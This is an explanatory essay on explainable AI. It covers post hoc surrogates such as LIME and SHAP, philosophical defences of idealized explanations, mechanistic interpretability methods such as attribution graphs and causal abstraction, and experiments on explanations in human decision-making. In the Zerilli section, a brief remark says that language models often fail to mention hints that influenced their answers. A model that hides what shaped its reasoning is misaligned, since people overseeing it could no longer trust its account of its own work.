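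Rudin thinks something like this happened when the news organisation ProPublica investigated COMPAS. ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS's outputs, found that the linear model depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that COMPAS seems to be nonlinear and may well not depend on race beyond race's correlations with age and criminal history. She would like researchers to call such surrogates "summaries of predictions" rather than explanations.

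Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, calls this criticism the rationalization objection. He quotes Babic and colleagues, who call the apparent advantage of post hoc explanations "fool's gold" and the understanding they produce "ersatz". *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (2025) reports that some critics in medicine go further and say these explanations are meant to appease users who might otherwise question a system.

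Fleisher restates the objection in a more careful form:

- Explanation models don't compute the same function as the black box.
- They are also imperfectly faithful to it, so they sometimes make different predictions.
- A model with both of these faults probably doesn't provide a significant degree of understanding.
- Therefore post hoc explanations don't provide a significant degree of understanding.

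He grants that explanation models have both faults. LIME fits a linear equation, and a deep network is nothing like one. But he argues that a model with these faults can still help people understand, because scientists learn from models with the same faults all the time.

### Explanations as idealizations

The ideal gas law, PV = nRT, relates the pressure P and volume V of a gas to its amount n and temperature T, where R is a constant. The theory behind it treats molecules as perfectly elastic spheres that take up negligible space and don't attract one another, though no real molecules are like this. Philosophers call this sort of deliberate misrepresentation an idealization. The van der Waals equation adds terms for the molecules' interactions and is accurate in a wider range of conditions, but a student who learns only the ideal gas law still understands gases better than before.

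Fleisher's other main example comes from biology. Vampire bats have to feed every night, and a bat that has fed will regurgitate blood for one that hasn't. Biologists use a model to explain how this habit could evolve. In the model, pairs of bats repeatedly choose whether to share, and those that return favours do better in the long run. The model assumes an infinite population that reproduces asexually. These assumptions are far from true, but they remove the effects of chance and sexual reproduction, which would otherwise obscure the benefit of returning favours.

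Fleisher argues that idealizations help by making a model simple enough to grasp, by flagging what makes no important difference, and by suppressing some real influences so that others stand out. He finds all three in LIME. Its linear equations are simple enough to work through with pen and paper. When it explains an image, it greys out the regions that mattered little, in effect setting their influence to zero. It also covers only small changes to the input, which Fleisher thinks are usually the ones people care about. A loan applicant would rather hear that a slightly higher income would change the decision than hear about an enormous change to her existing loans.

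He also cites a case in which LIME showed that a classifier was using snow in the background to tell wolves from huskies. LIME's linear equation was a false description of the network's computation, but it correctly identified the network's reliance on snow, which is what a developer needed to know.

So whether a falsehood matters depends on the question. The surrogate that mentions only the guarantor is harmless to an applicant who has one and wonders whether to send in more payslips, but it misleads an applicant with a high income and no guarantor who wonders whether to pay off her debts. Likewise, a surrogate that uses race might predict fairly well who gets high risk scores, but it can't show whether the tool uses race.

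Fleisher considers a sceptic who asks how anyone can know that an explanation isn't a just-so story, given that nobody fully understands the original model. He answers that scientists who study bats or the climate are in roughly the same position, and trust their models because the models fit the evidence and predict well. Biologists can't rerun the evolution of bats, but people who study machine-learning models can rerun a model on any input, so they are, if anything, better off.

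He admits that current methods often don't meet this standard. LIME and SHAP can pick out different features as the most important for the same decision, and some methods aren't robust to adversarial attacks. He writes that successful uses "may (or may not) be relatively rare at the moment". He concludes only that post hoc explanation isn't misguided in principle, and the gas law seems enough to establish that.

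### Zerilli's comparison with human reasons

In *Explaining machine learning decisions*, Zerilli defends explanations that leave out the computation by comparing them to the reasons people give. He is concerned with explanations that help someone judge whether a decision was justified. When a council bans tall buildings, the public wants to know the two or three considerations that mattered to most councillors, such as a wish to protect local parks, and doesn't ask for brain scans. If a model takes over a person's job, and both are too complex to follow in detail, Zerilli thinks they should meet the same standard unless there is a special reason for a different one.

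Zerilli argues that in many cases an explanation need only be brief and predict the system's behaviour well. People keep their explanations brief by talking about beliefs and desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett called predicting what something will do by treating it as a rational agent the intentional stance. To predict a chess computer's next move, it's far easier to assume that it wants to win and knows the rules than to trace the electrons in its circuits. Zerilli claims only that describing machines this way is useful, not that they literally have beliefs.

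Suppose we attribute a few beliefs to a tool that scores prisoners' risk, such as that risk is high when an offence scores above 8 for seriousness and the offender is over 21, and that good behaviour means low risk. Anyone can then predict that a well-behaved 18-year-old whose first offence scores 7 will be rated low risk. This example is invented, but Zerilli cites a real tool with 137 variables whose output researchers could predict from age and number of previous convictions alone.

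Zerilli also uses prediction to check explanations. To know why a system made a decision, he says, we need to know that the factors in the explanation were really at work, and we test this by asking whether they would reliably predict the same outcome again. He requires the predictions to be significantly better than chance and no worse than predictions based on human decision-makers' explanations, though he concedes that the human standard may be impossible to measure.

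He therefore disagrees with Rudin about explanations that cite race when the model uses age and criminal history. He grants that such an explanation is "in some measure misleading", but still considers it valuable if it predicts the scores accurately, because it reflects a real correlation. More generally, he accepts that post hoc explanations can mislead, but denies that imperfect fidelity is the reason.

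He is right about fidelity, but his examples suggest that predictive accuracy isn't enough. He says that if a tool linked a defendant's Hispanic heritage to high criminality, knowing this would help the defendant challenge the score legally. But if the model used only age and criminal history, a defendant given the race explanation might bring the same challenge, and its central claim would be false. The defendant might have a good but separate complaint about unequal outcomes. The race explanation would also tend to fail for people who don't fit the usual correlation between race and criminal history, such as an older black defendant with no record. An explanation can predict a model's outputs well across a typical population and still cite the wrong one of two correlated features, so someone has to vary the features separately to find out which one the model uses.

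Zerilli recognises other limits. If many features contribute equally to an outcome, a short list of them may predict it badly. People repairing a malfunctioning system also need a deeper account of it. And he assumes that the systems he discusses are too unsophisticated to have deceptive motives. That may be fair for a classifier that scores prisoners, but it is riskier for language models, which often don't mention a hint that influenced their answers.

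### What the user has to know

The comparison with science has a weakness. The ideal gas law is safe to use because chemists know what it distorts, and Fleisher himself says its limits are well understood. A chemist working at high pressure, where the molecules crowd together, knows to switch to a better equation. The law would be much more dangerous if it failed at unknown pressures and its users didn't know about molecules.

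Flagging has the same requirement. On Fleisher's account, it works because any competent user sees at once that the value is absurd and infers that the modeller has set something aside. A physicist who reads the gas law, for example, does not conclude that molecules never interact. But when a loan applicant sees a weight of zero beside "debt", it could mean that the model ignores debt, that debt would matter only if it changed a lot, or that LIME dropped it to keep the list short. Nothing about the zero looks absurd, so she will probably take it literally.

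If SHAP then gives debt a large score, the applicant can't tell which method has distorted something she cares about, or whether the two measure slightly different things. A researcher could investigate by changing the debt figure and running the model again. The applicant usually has only the explanation, which is the situation that worried Gilpin and colleagues.

The bank can help her judge when to rely on the explanation without revealing the whole model. It could state, for instance, that it tested the explanation only on applicants whose incomes were within £5,000 of hers, and that the explanation agreed with the model for 97 per cent of them. She would then know the error rate within that range, and she would know not to rely on the explanation outside it.

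## The view that an explanation must identify causes inside the model

If a bank reports that its explanation agrees with its model for 97 per cent of similar applicants, an applicant knows how far to trust the explanation's predictions, but not whether it describes how the model reaches its decisions. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the internal workings of neural networks, want explanations that describe this process.

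### Same decisions, different computations

The loan rule "G or (I and D)" is equivalent to "(G or I) and (G or D)". Suppose the bank has two small networks, one for each version, that code yes as 1 and no as 0. The first has an inner unit that computes I + D − 1, or 0 if that is negative. This unit equals 1 only if income is high and debt is low, and the network approves if G plus the unit is at least 1. The second has two inner units, G + I and G + D, each capped at 1, and approves only if both equal 1. The two networks make the same decision on all eight inputs.

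Then a clerk submits a blank application, and the software codes each unknown fact as 0.5. In the first network, the inner unit is 0 and the total is 0.5, so the network rejects the application. In the second, both units reach 1, and the network approves the loan. Nobody could have predicted that approval from even a perfect description of the eight ordinary decisions.

An engineer could have found the problem by running a blank application, but only if she had thought to try one. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, argue that a large model has too many possible inputs for anyone to check each one. A description of its behaviour therefore either leaves out much of the input space or lumps different cases together, and they advise against relying on such a description when the stakes are high.

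They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model. Their stricter standard, explanatory faithfulness, also requires the intermediate values that the explanation predicts at each layer to be close to the values the network computes there. "G or (I and D)" is behaviourally faithful to both of the bank's networks, but it correctly describes the steps of only the first.

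### Four conditions for a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi count an explanation as mechanistic only if it is "model-level", "ontic", "causal-mechanistic" and "falsifiable".

A model-level explanation concerns the neural network itself, not the system around it. A language model only assigns probabilities to the next token (a word or part of a word). Other software picks a token, feeds it back in, and may add tools such as web search. The model-level condition excludes stated reasoning because the whole system produces a chain of thought. Ayonrinde and Jaburi admit that this condition is a limitation, since people deal with systems, and an account of one network may explain little about a group of AI agents working together.

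An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. If someone says that the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed a pen off the desk, they describe a chain of causes, but the explanation isn't ontic because the aether doesn't exist. LIME's linear equation fails this condition because its weights belong to the surrogate and not to the network. The beliefs that Zerilli attributes to a risk-scoring tool also fail it if they are only a useful fiction. Fleisher's defence of idealizations doesn't make either explanation ontic, since ontic explanations are meant to exclude idealizations.

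To judge whether a feature inside a network is real, Ayonrinde and Jaburi adopt Jacqueline Harding's three criteria for saying that a pattern of activity represents something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and researchers must be able to make the model misrepresent its input by inserting the pattern where it doesn't belong. The experiment that made Claude 3.5 Haiku answer "Sacramento" to a question about Dallas tested the third criterion.

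A causal-mechanistic explanation traces every step from cause to effect. The law "all metals expand when heated" explains why a heated rod expands, but a mechanistic explanation would describe how its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart. Most post hoc methods don't provide this kind of explanation. An input gradient or a counterfactual shows how the output would change, but not the steps that produce the change. ProPublica's linear model of COMPAS identified only a statistical association. Similarly, "a guarantor is enough for approval" is true of both of the bank's networks but doesn't describe how either one works.

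In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi find that clustering fails the same test. Clustering sorts inputs into groups and treats a typical member of each group as a guide to the rest. They rate sparse autoencoders as partly meeting the test, and note that some of the features sparse autoencoders produce may have little effect on the model's output. They suggest that researchers who only catalogue features may resemble a biologist who names every beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact.

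A falsifiable explanation makes predictions that someone can test. A heat map with no accompanying claim makes no such predictions. Clustering is more falsifiable because anyone can check whether the inputs in a cluster get similar outputs.

These conditions define only mechanistic explanation, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that methods outside the definition may well be useful. But they also make the stronger claim that a network which generalises well already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, made up of computations over the concepts it has learned. They contrast the search for this explanation with post hoc methods, which may produce "just-so stories" that happen to match the network on some inputs. On this view, "a guarantor is enough" still needs explaining. Ross and colleagues would accept it as an explanation because it is reliable information about the decision rule. They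 are partly answering a different question, about who gets a loan rather than how the network decides.

An explanation can meet the four conditions without being good. A complete trace of a network's arithmetic is about as unhelpful as a printout of its weights, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi want explanations in terms of concepts that people can grasp. That requires humans to be able to learn the network's important concepts, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi conjecture but don't try to prove.

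### Testing a mechanism by changing it

Researchers usually test a claimed mechanism by predicting what will happen if an internal part changes, making the change, and comparing the result with the prediction. The theory of causal abstraction makes this precise. Under this theory, a simple causal model is an abstraction of a network if researchers can match the simple model's variables to groups of neurons so that setting a variable to some value has the same effect as making the corresponding change to its neurons.

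A simple causal model of the loan decision might have one intermediate variable, V, which is true if income is high and debt is low. The model approves the loan if G or V is true. The engineer hypothesizes that the inner unit of the first network plays the role of V. To test this, she runs an application with no guarantor, high income and low debt, and records the unit's value, which is 1. She then runs an application with "no" for all three facts, but replaces the unit's value with the recorded 1. The simple model predicts approval, because V is now true. The network computes 0 + 1 = 1 and also approves. The network matches the simple model for all 64 possible choices of the two applications.

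Now suppose she claims that the G + D unit in the second network plays the role of V. The same swap sets that unit to 1, but the G + I unit is still 0, so the network refuses and the prediction is wrong. The claim gives the right prediction for 44 of the 64 swaps, so she could easily have missed the problem if she had tried only one. For example, the prediction would have been right if the second applicant had had a high income.

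Researchers call the share of correct predictions interchange intervention accuracy. For larger networks, they usually estimate it from randomly sampled inputs (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025, *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*). A wrong hypothesis can therefore get a perfect score on a sample.

### Attribution graphs and their error terms

The engineer knew which units to test because she had only a few. A large language model has far too many neurons for that, and most of them take part in several unrelated tasks. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method Anthropic developed for finding better units than neurons and drawing the connections between them. The method produces an attribution graph. The diagram linking Dallas to Texas and Austin is a simplified example.

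The first step is to train an extra network, a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers, which process information at each token. If y is the output of one of these layers and ŷ is the transcoder's reconstruction, training minimises the sum of ‖ŷ − y‖² over the layers, plus a penalty that keeps most of the transcoder's features inactive. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active at each token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7 per cent.

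Substituting the transcoder for the original layers gives a "replacement model". For a smaller 18-layer language model, the best replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues excluded easy prompts by testing only those that the original answered correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence.

A replacement that often disagrees with the original is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer, so the researchers build a corrected version for each prompt. They add an error term to each layer, equal to the difference between the layer's original output and the reconstruction. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how much information each token takes from earlier ones, and hold them fixed. The corrected version reproduces the original model's output exactly. The error terms would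 produce this match however bad the transcoder was, so it isn't evidence that the explanation is right.

Each arrow in the graph has a strength aₛ·w, where aₛ is the activity of the source feature and w is its effect on the target per unit of activity. The strengths of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input. Error terms have arrows leading out but none leading in, so the graph shows how much they influence the answer but not what they represent or where they come from.

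This lets the researchers measure part of what they are missing. On one sample prompt, a graph had a "completeness" score of 0.80, which roughly means that features and prompt tokens, not error terms, supplied four-fifths of the input to the important nodes. The graph scored 0.61 on a stricter measure, which counts only influence that can be traced back to the prompt.

Making a graph readable means leaving more out of it. For a prompt about an acronym, a graph of 236 nodes had a "completeness" score of 0.87. The default pruning cut it to 55 nodes, with a score of 0.70, and heavier pruning left 27 nodes, with a score of 0.58. Researchers then group the remaining nodes by hand and draw the simplified diagrams that most readers see. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately didn't measure how much of the behaviour these diagrams account for, because the diagrams often omit dull but necessary parts.

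The error terms don't record everything the method misses. When the model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", the graph gives the word "National" very little influence. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word acts mainly by directing the model's attention, which the method treats as fixed. The word's low influence in the graph therefore doesn't show that it matters little to the model's answer.

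### How well the graphs survive intervention

An attribution graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues treat it as a source of hypotheses about Claude 3.5 Haiku, which they then test on Haiku itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for saying a capital stayed about the same, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed the "capital" features, the features for saying a capital weakened and the Texas features barely changed. The researchers had chosen the labels and groups before they saw these results, so it is less likely that they fitted the diagram to the data afterwards. They also found that the model used a shortcut alongside the two-step route, so "it works out the state first" is true but partial.

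Some interventions are weaker tests than they look. When Lindsey and colleagues change a cross-layer feature, they fix the model's activity up to a chosen layer, so certain effects before that layer automatically agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's output.

Ameisen and colleagues also tested the graphs more systematically. They ranked pairs of features by how strongly the first influenced the second according to the graph, and again by the measured effect on the second of removing the first. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.72. They then made the same changes in the corrected replacement model and in the original. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means identical directions), but the discrepancies grew significantly over further layers. A claim about one link in a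 graph is therefore safer than a claim about a long chain, unless someone has tested the whole chain.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of prompts, but this is their own judgement, and they say it is difficult to quantify precisely. They also describe their published cases as a biased sample of successes. In one case, a model writing a rhyming couplet had features for the rhyme word "rabbit" active before it began the second line. Changing the planned word at that point changed how the line ended. The researchers found such features in about half of the poems they investigated. For the others, they couldn't tell whether the model hadn't planned ahead or the transcoder had failed to capture the plan. Anthropic warns that some of what the method shows may be an artifact of the tools.

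Other researchers have since begun to use and check the method. *Circuit-Tracer*, a software library from 2025, finds these circuits and intervenes on them in models of up to 14 billion parameters. *ADAG* (2026) cites work that found a very similar two-step circuit for state capitals in Llama 3.1 8B. Finding it in another company's model is better evidence than another diagram of Claude would be. *ADAG* also automates grouping and labelling features, which the earlier studies of this circuit did by hand.

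*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies attribution graphs to whole turns of a conversation instead of single tokens. In one test, a model received twelve paragraphs of instructions and eight questions, each written to draw on a particular paragraph. The attribution to that paragraph rose in every case, in all three transcoder architectures. Locating the right part of the prompt is a weaker result than getting the intermediate steps right.

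Attribution graphs also matter to philosophers who ask whether a model understands its answers or has only learned a superficial association. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) discusses a case in which Claude 3.5 Haiku, given a prompt about a pregnant patient, suggested asking about visual disturbances. The graph indicated that the model had first diagnosed preeclampsia. When the researchers suppressed that diagnosis, the model mainly suggested asking about decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis. The original answer alone could not have shown whether the model reached it through a diagnosis or a superficial association.

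A graph can also fall short of the mechanistic standard. *Risk and Refusal* (2026) combines graphs from 20 responses by three small models to people disclosing suicidal thoughts. It describes the results as showing which concepts recur, "not causal mechanisms". For one of the models, Qwen2.5-1.5B, no suitable transcoder existed, so the researchers traced its responses through Qwen3-1.7B. The resulting graphs describe Qwen3-1.7B, so they can't identify causes inside Qwen2.5-1.5B.

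### Several mechanisms for one network

Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that two research teams published contradictory mechanisms for how the same model performed the same task. One team may have made a mistake, but Méloux and colleagues found that explanations can conflict even when they all pass the standard tests perfectly.

Researchers trained a very small network, with two hidden layers of three neurons each, to compute XOR, which is true if exactly one of its two inputs is true. A network can do this by checking that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or by checking separately for "A without B" and "B without A". The network was small enough for the researchers to search for explanations exhaustively instead of stopping at the first that worked.

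They first looked for circuits by running every possible subnetwork on its own, and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the network's activity, and found an average of 535.8. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two candidate algorithms and searching for neurons that could play the role of each variable. Both algorithms achieved perfect interchange intervention accuracy, and there were 159 ways of placing them in the network.

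A single neuron's activity can fit more than one description. Suppose a neuron adds two binary inputs, A and B, giving 0, 1 or 2. It computes "A or B" if the cut-off is between 0 and 1, and "A and B" if the cut-off is between 1 and 2.

The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of ways to place an algorithm rose from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks for which the search found nothing. No network had exactly one circuit interpretation. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to four gates.

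These counts overstate the disagreement somewhat. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm in different neurons as two incompatible explanations, and they count two circuits separately even if the only difference is an unnecessary connection. XOR also has only four basic inputs, so a false explanation has few chances to fail. But these points don't account for two different algorithms both getting perfect scores in the same network.

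The researchers also trained a larger network to tell handwritten 0s from 1s. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits. They acknowledge that language models are very different from these networks and may not have the same problem, but they think anyone who believes it disappears at larger scales needs to show why.

### Stricter tests or several valid explanations

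One response to finding several explanations is to prefer the simplest. In Méloux and colleagues' experiments, this still left more than one, and they doubt that one extra neuron is a good reason to dismiss a completely different explanation.

A more promising response is to test what an explanation leaves out. Suppose the bank's first network had two copies of its inner unit, and either was enough for approval. A circuit containing either copy alone would make all eight decisions correctly, but both of these circuits fail the "completeness" criterion that Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe. It requires a circuit C to behave like the full model M even after researchers remove any set of parts K from both, so that |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| stays small, where F measures performance. If researchers remove the one copy in such a circuit, it can no longer approve anyone without a guarantor, but the full network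 can still use the other copy, so only a circuit with both copies passes.

This criterion would eliminate many of the extra circuits, but it can conflict with the demand for a small circuit. For large models, researchers can usually find only approximate solutions. Méloux and colleagues suggest moving towards full causal abstraction, which would require an explanation to account for every state of the network and justify each omission causally. They also discuss a proposal to trust explanations only after they pass several kinds of test. Another approach uses a proposed mechanism to derive guaranteed bounds on a model's accuracy.

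Ayonrinde and Jaburi believe that there is a unique explanation to find. They adapt an argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of scientific theories would be a miracle if the theories weren't roughly true. Similarly, if an explanation predicts a network's activity at every layer, including after interventions, it would be a remarkable coincidence if the explanation were wrong. The XOR results show that such coincidences can be common when the network is tiny and the explanation has to predict only whether each gate is on or off. Passing the usual tests therefore isn't enough, though the results don't refute the argument for explanations that predict activity in much more detail. Ayonrinde and Jaburi themselves suspect that the tests researchers run may be much too weak.

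The alternative is to accept several explanations. *Onto-Epistemological Analysis of AI Explanations* (Mattioli, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) states that explanations of a model's decisions "are almost never unique", and that explanation methods differ in whether they assume a true explanation exists independently of people. Méloux and colleagues note that physicists use both the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics, which posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. They also describe a dispute about a method that could activate pathways the network doesn't normally use, and so misrepresent its mechanism. The method's defenders replied, in part, that its explanations still let people predict and control the network.

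That reply is adequate if someone wants only prediction and control, and the predictions hold in the conditions she cares about. It would not satisfy the bank's engineer. "G or (I and D)" and "(G or I) and (G or D)" predict the same eight decisions, but she needs to know, before a blank application arrives, which computation her network performs. If two explanations imply different results for some input or intervention, she can run that experiment and reject at least one. If they never differ, she seems to lose nothing by using either.

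A partial claim can hold despite this uncertainty, even if no description of the complete algorithm does. Researchers may later disagree about how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the sentence about Dallas, but any account must fit the result of swapping Texas for California.

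## The view that an explanation is whatever helps a person with a task

The bank's engineer has to fix her network, so she needs to know which computation it performs. An applicant who was refused a loan wants to know what to change, and a loan officer wants to know whether to accept the model's recommendation. On the practical view, these people need different explanations, and nobody can judge an explanation without knowing who wants it and what for.

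### Whose question it is

Kasirzadeh (2021), in *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, imagines Nora, a competent job candidate who asks why a company rejected her on an algorithm's recommendation. Part of the answer is about her features: which ones correlate with the prediction, which ones the prediction depends on, and how she compares with someone like Aron, who has a very similar CV but stayed longer in his earlier jobs and got the job. The rest is about the system's design, including the mathematics of its training, the facts its designers chose to represent a candidate, and the data. If the training data had covered only applicants under 24, for instance, the algorithm would have learned different patterns.

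Few people need all of this. An operator needs a description of the inputs and outputs, while Nora wants to know what counted against her. A policy maker may care more about what the designers chose to measure. Kasirzadeh cites research on systems that allocate healthcare, where using predicted costs to measure the benefit of care led to bad outcomes for Black patients. A list of the features that mattered for one patient probably wouldn't expose that choice.

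Kasirzadeh holds that an explanation must be true, however useful it is, because Nora wants facts rather than a plausible story. But in Kasirzadeh's view, a true explanation can still be a bad one. If the system marked Nora down for being a woman, "because she is female" is true but not a good explanation, since gender shouldn't have counted. This seems to blame the explanation for a fault in the system. If Nora wants to challenge the decision, that explanation is probably the most useful thing the company could tell her.

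### Understanding as the aim

In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez wants researchers to stop trying to define explanation, a word whose use in AI he calls a "conceptual jumble", and to aim instead for understanding, which they can test. A student may know that carbon dioxide causes global warming, but she understands the warming only if she also grasps how carbon dioxide causes it. For Páez, people show understanding by using what they know, whether to say what would happen if things were different or to repair, improve or even game a system.

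He rejects the claim by Erasmus and colleagues that a network's weights already explain its outputs. His argument that nobody can verify which parameters a network is using is weak, because a developer can print them. His better argument is that the deductive account needs general laws, and a list of weights describes one particular artefact.

Páez also drops the requirement that explanations be true. He borrows a phrase from the philosopher Catherine Elgin and says a surrogate need only be "true enough" for its purpose. A scientist may need a detailed map of causes, while someone else may manage with a small decision tree that includes a few spurious correlations. He prefers surrogates for the whole model to counterfactuals about one case, which show an applicant how to change the result but not why it changes. His evidence for this is mixed. In one experiment he cites, rules helped people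 identify the factor behind a system's advice but did not help them predict its advice in new situations.

This standard allows an explanation to contain falsehoods, but it is still fairly demanding. On Páez's account, someone who accepts a model's advice because it came with a reassuring sentence doesn't understand the model any better, since she hasn't learned to predict or repair it.

### The value of an explanation in a decision

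Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, measure something else: how much better people decide when they have the explanation. Their starting point is a decision task, which has four parts:

- a set of states S, the possible facts that the person doesn't know
- a set of actions A
- a payoff u(a, s) for taking action a when the state is s
- a prior probability for each state

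In the main example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy. The payoff is 1 if she orders it and the patient has the disease, 0 if she orders it and the patient is healthy, and a fixed number ε between 0 and 1 if she doesn't order it. With ε = 0.5, ordering the biopsy has the higher expected payoff whenever the probability of disease is above 0.5.

Before acting, the physician sees a signal that may include the patient's data x, the model's prediction ŷ and an explanation z. Guo and colleagues treat the explanation as computed from the other two, z = E(ŷ, x). This definition covers heat maps, rules, counterfactuals and lists of active features inside a network.

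To put a value on a signal V, they imagine an ideal reasoner who knows how often each signal occurs together with each state. On seeing a particular signal v, she works out the probability of every state and takes the action with the highest expected payoff. Her average payoff is

R(V) = E_v [ max_a E( u(a, s) | v ) ].

Without a signal, she has to choose one action for everybody and gets R(∅) = max_a E[u(a, s)]. The value of the signal is R(V) − R(∅). No real person who has only the same signal can do better on average than R(V).

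An explanation does not help the ideal reasoner if she already has the input and the prediction. The input x and prediction ŷ determine the explanation z, which she can work out instantly, so p(s | x, ŷ, z) = p(s | x, ŷ). Her beliefs stay the same, so she takes the same action and gets the same payoff. By the same reasoning, the prediction does not help her if she already has everything the model used.

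Anyone who offers an explanation is therefore assuming that its readers are not ideal reasoners. This is a safe assumption, because an ideal reasoner would know exactly how patients' data relate to disease, and physicians who knew that would hardly need a model. Guo and colleagues describe two ways in which an explanation could help a reader. She may not take in all the information in an X-ray, and a heat map may make some of what she missed easier to extract. Or she may have sound beliefs but choose carelessly, and the explanation may help her judge whether the prediction is right. But a reader who knows nothing about how the data or the predictions relate to the true state has no basis for judging an explanation. She benefits only if it includes direct information about that state, such as the probability that the prediction is correct.

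### A hundred loans

Suppose the loan model has approved 100 applications. The bank's software keeps recording a guarantor after the guarantee has expired. The expiry date is in the file, but the model doesn't use it.

| Why the model approved | Applications | Will repay | Will default |
|---|---|---|---|
| High income and low debt | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Guarantor, guarantee current | 30 | 27 | 3 |
| Guarantor, guarantee expired | 20 | 4 | 16 |

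A loan officer decides whether to confirm each approval, and scores 1 for confirming a loan that the applicant will repay or refusing one that would end in default. With no information about individual applicants, the best policy is to confirm them all, which is right 76 times out of 100, so the no-information score, R(∅), is 0.76. An ideal reasoner with the files would refuse the 20 applicants whose guarantees have expired and be right 88 times. An explanation could therefore add at most 0.12 to R(∅).

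Now suppose the bank prints a true explanation on each file, either "approved for income and debt" or "approved for guarantor". Of the 50 applicants with guarantors, 31 will repay, so an officer who saw only the explanation would still confirm every approval and score no higher. But the explanation can help an officer who has the files and is too busy to read them. Without it, she confirms every approval and scores 0.76. With it, she looks up the date in half of the guarantor files, finds 10 expired guarantees and refuses those applicants. She is right about 8 of them and wrong about 2, so her score rises to 0.82.

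Guo and colleagues call this gain of 0.06 the behavioural value of the explanation. In practice, researchers have to measure it by giving the explanation to some people and not to others. They can then compare it with the 0.12 that was available, and with how much of that 0.12 people already capture unaided, which was none for the busy officer.

### The paper's own cases

For the biopsy task, Guo and colleagues used hospital records and chest X-rays, and found that the data could raise the ideal reasoner's payoff by about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the baseline. Examples of similar past patients carried more information than LIME or SHAP, but any explanation alone could raise the payoff much less than the full data could. These figures measure only potential benefit, because the researchers reconstructed the physicians' decisions from radiology reports and showed no explanations to anyone.

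Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two experiments. In one, people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and highlighting the words that mattered to a model raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. In the other, people judged whether book and beer reviews were positive, and four kinds of explanation changed their accuracy by between −2 and +1 percentage points. They argue that researchers could have predicted this failure, because almost none of the explanations contained information that people's decisions didn't already reflect.

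In the last case, the unknown state was a fact about the model itself, namely whether its developers had trained it on toxic comments. The explanations described the model's most important sparse-autoencoder features. Three features gave an ideal reasoner nearly all the available information. A language model made the judgements in place of people, and its accuracy rose by 2 points with three features and 4 points with five. Human auditors might do better or worse.

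### Experiments on people who decide with AI

In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars to judge whether asking prices were reasonable. Each participant saw 16 listings with photographs and specifications, along with a language model's advice, which was right for exactly 75 per cent of the listings. Half the participants also got a written explanation. Separately, half saw what the model had concluded from the photographs alone and from the specifications alone.

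Explanations raised accuracy by about 2.9 percentage points, which was statistically significant on the preregistered one-sided test. But the gain came from people agreeing with the AI more. They followed correct advice 74.6 per cent of the time with explanations and 69.9 per cent without. They overrode wrong advice 37.7 per cent of the time with explanations and 40.0 per cent without, a difference that could be due to chance. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the explanations didn't help people tell good advice from bad.

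The best of the four groups, which got both the explanations and the separate assessments, was right 66.9 per cent of the time, but anyone who accepted all the advice would have been right 75 per cent of the time. When people trust a fairly good system too little, almost anything that makes them agree with it more will improve their results.

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, reported a larger benefit. They had 101 American radiologists diagnose 20 cases each, and randomly assigned them to work without AI or with one of three kinds of output from GPT-4, a language model now several generations old. Radiologists who got a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those without AI (95 per cent confidence interval 5.3 to 19.2), and 7.2 points more accurate than those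 who got a diagnosis with little or no explanation (0.3 to 14.2). A list of five possible diagnoses helped much less.

Part of the 7.2 points may have come from better advice, because GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and 75 per cent when it didn't. Spitzer and colleagues found that the reasoning still helped in a regression that adjusted for this. But when they looked only at cases where the AI was equally right or wrong in every format, the reasoning had no significant effect.

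They suggest that the reasoning helped radiologists catch the AI's mistakes. Their figures support this when the reasoning is compared with the list of five diagnoses, whose first entry radiologists often accepted when it was wrong, but not when it is compared with the bare diagnosis. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses 30.4 per cent of the time with the reasoning, and between 25.0 and 30.6 per cent of the time without it.

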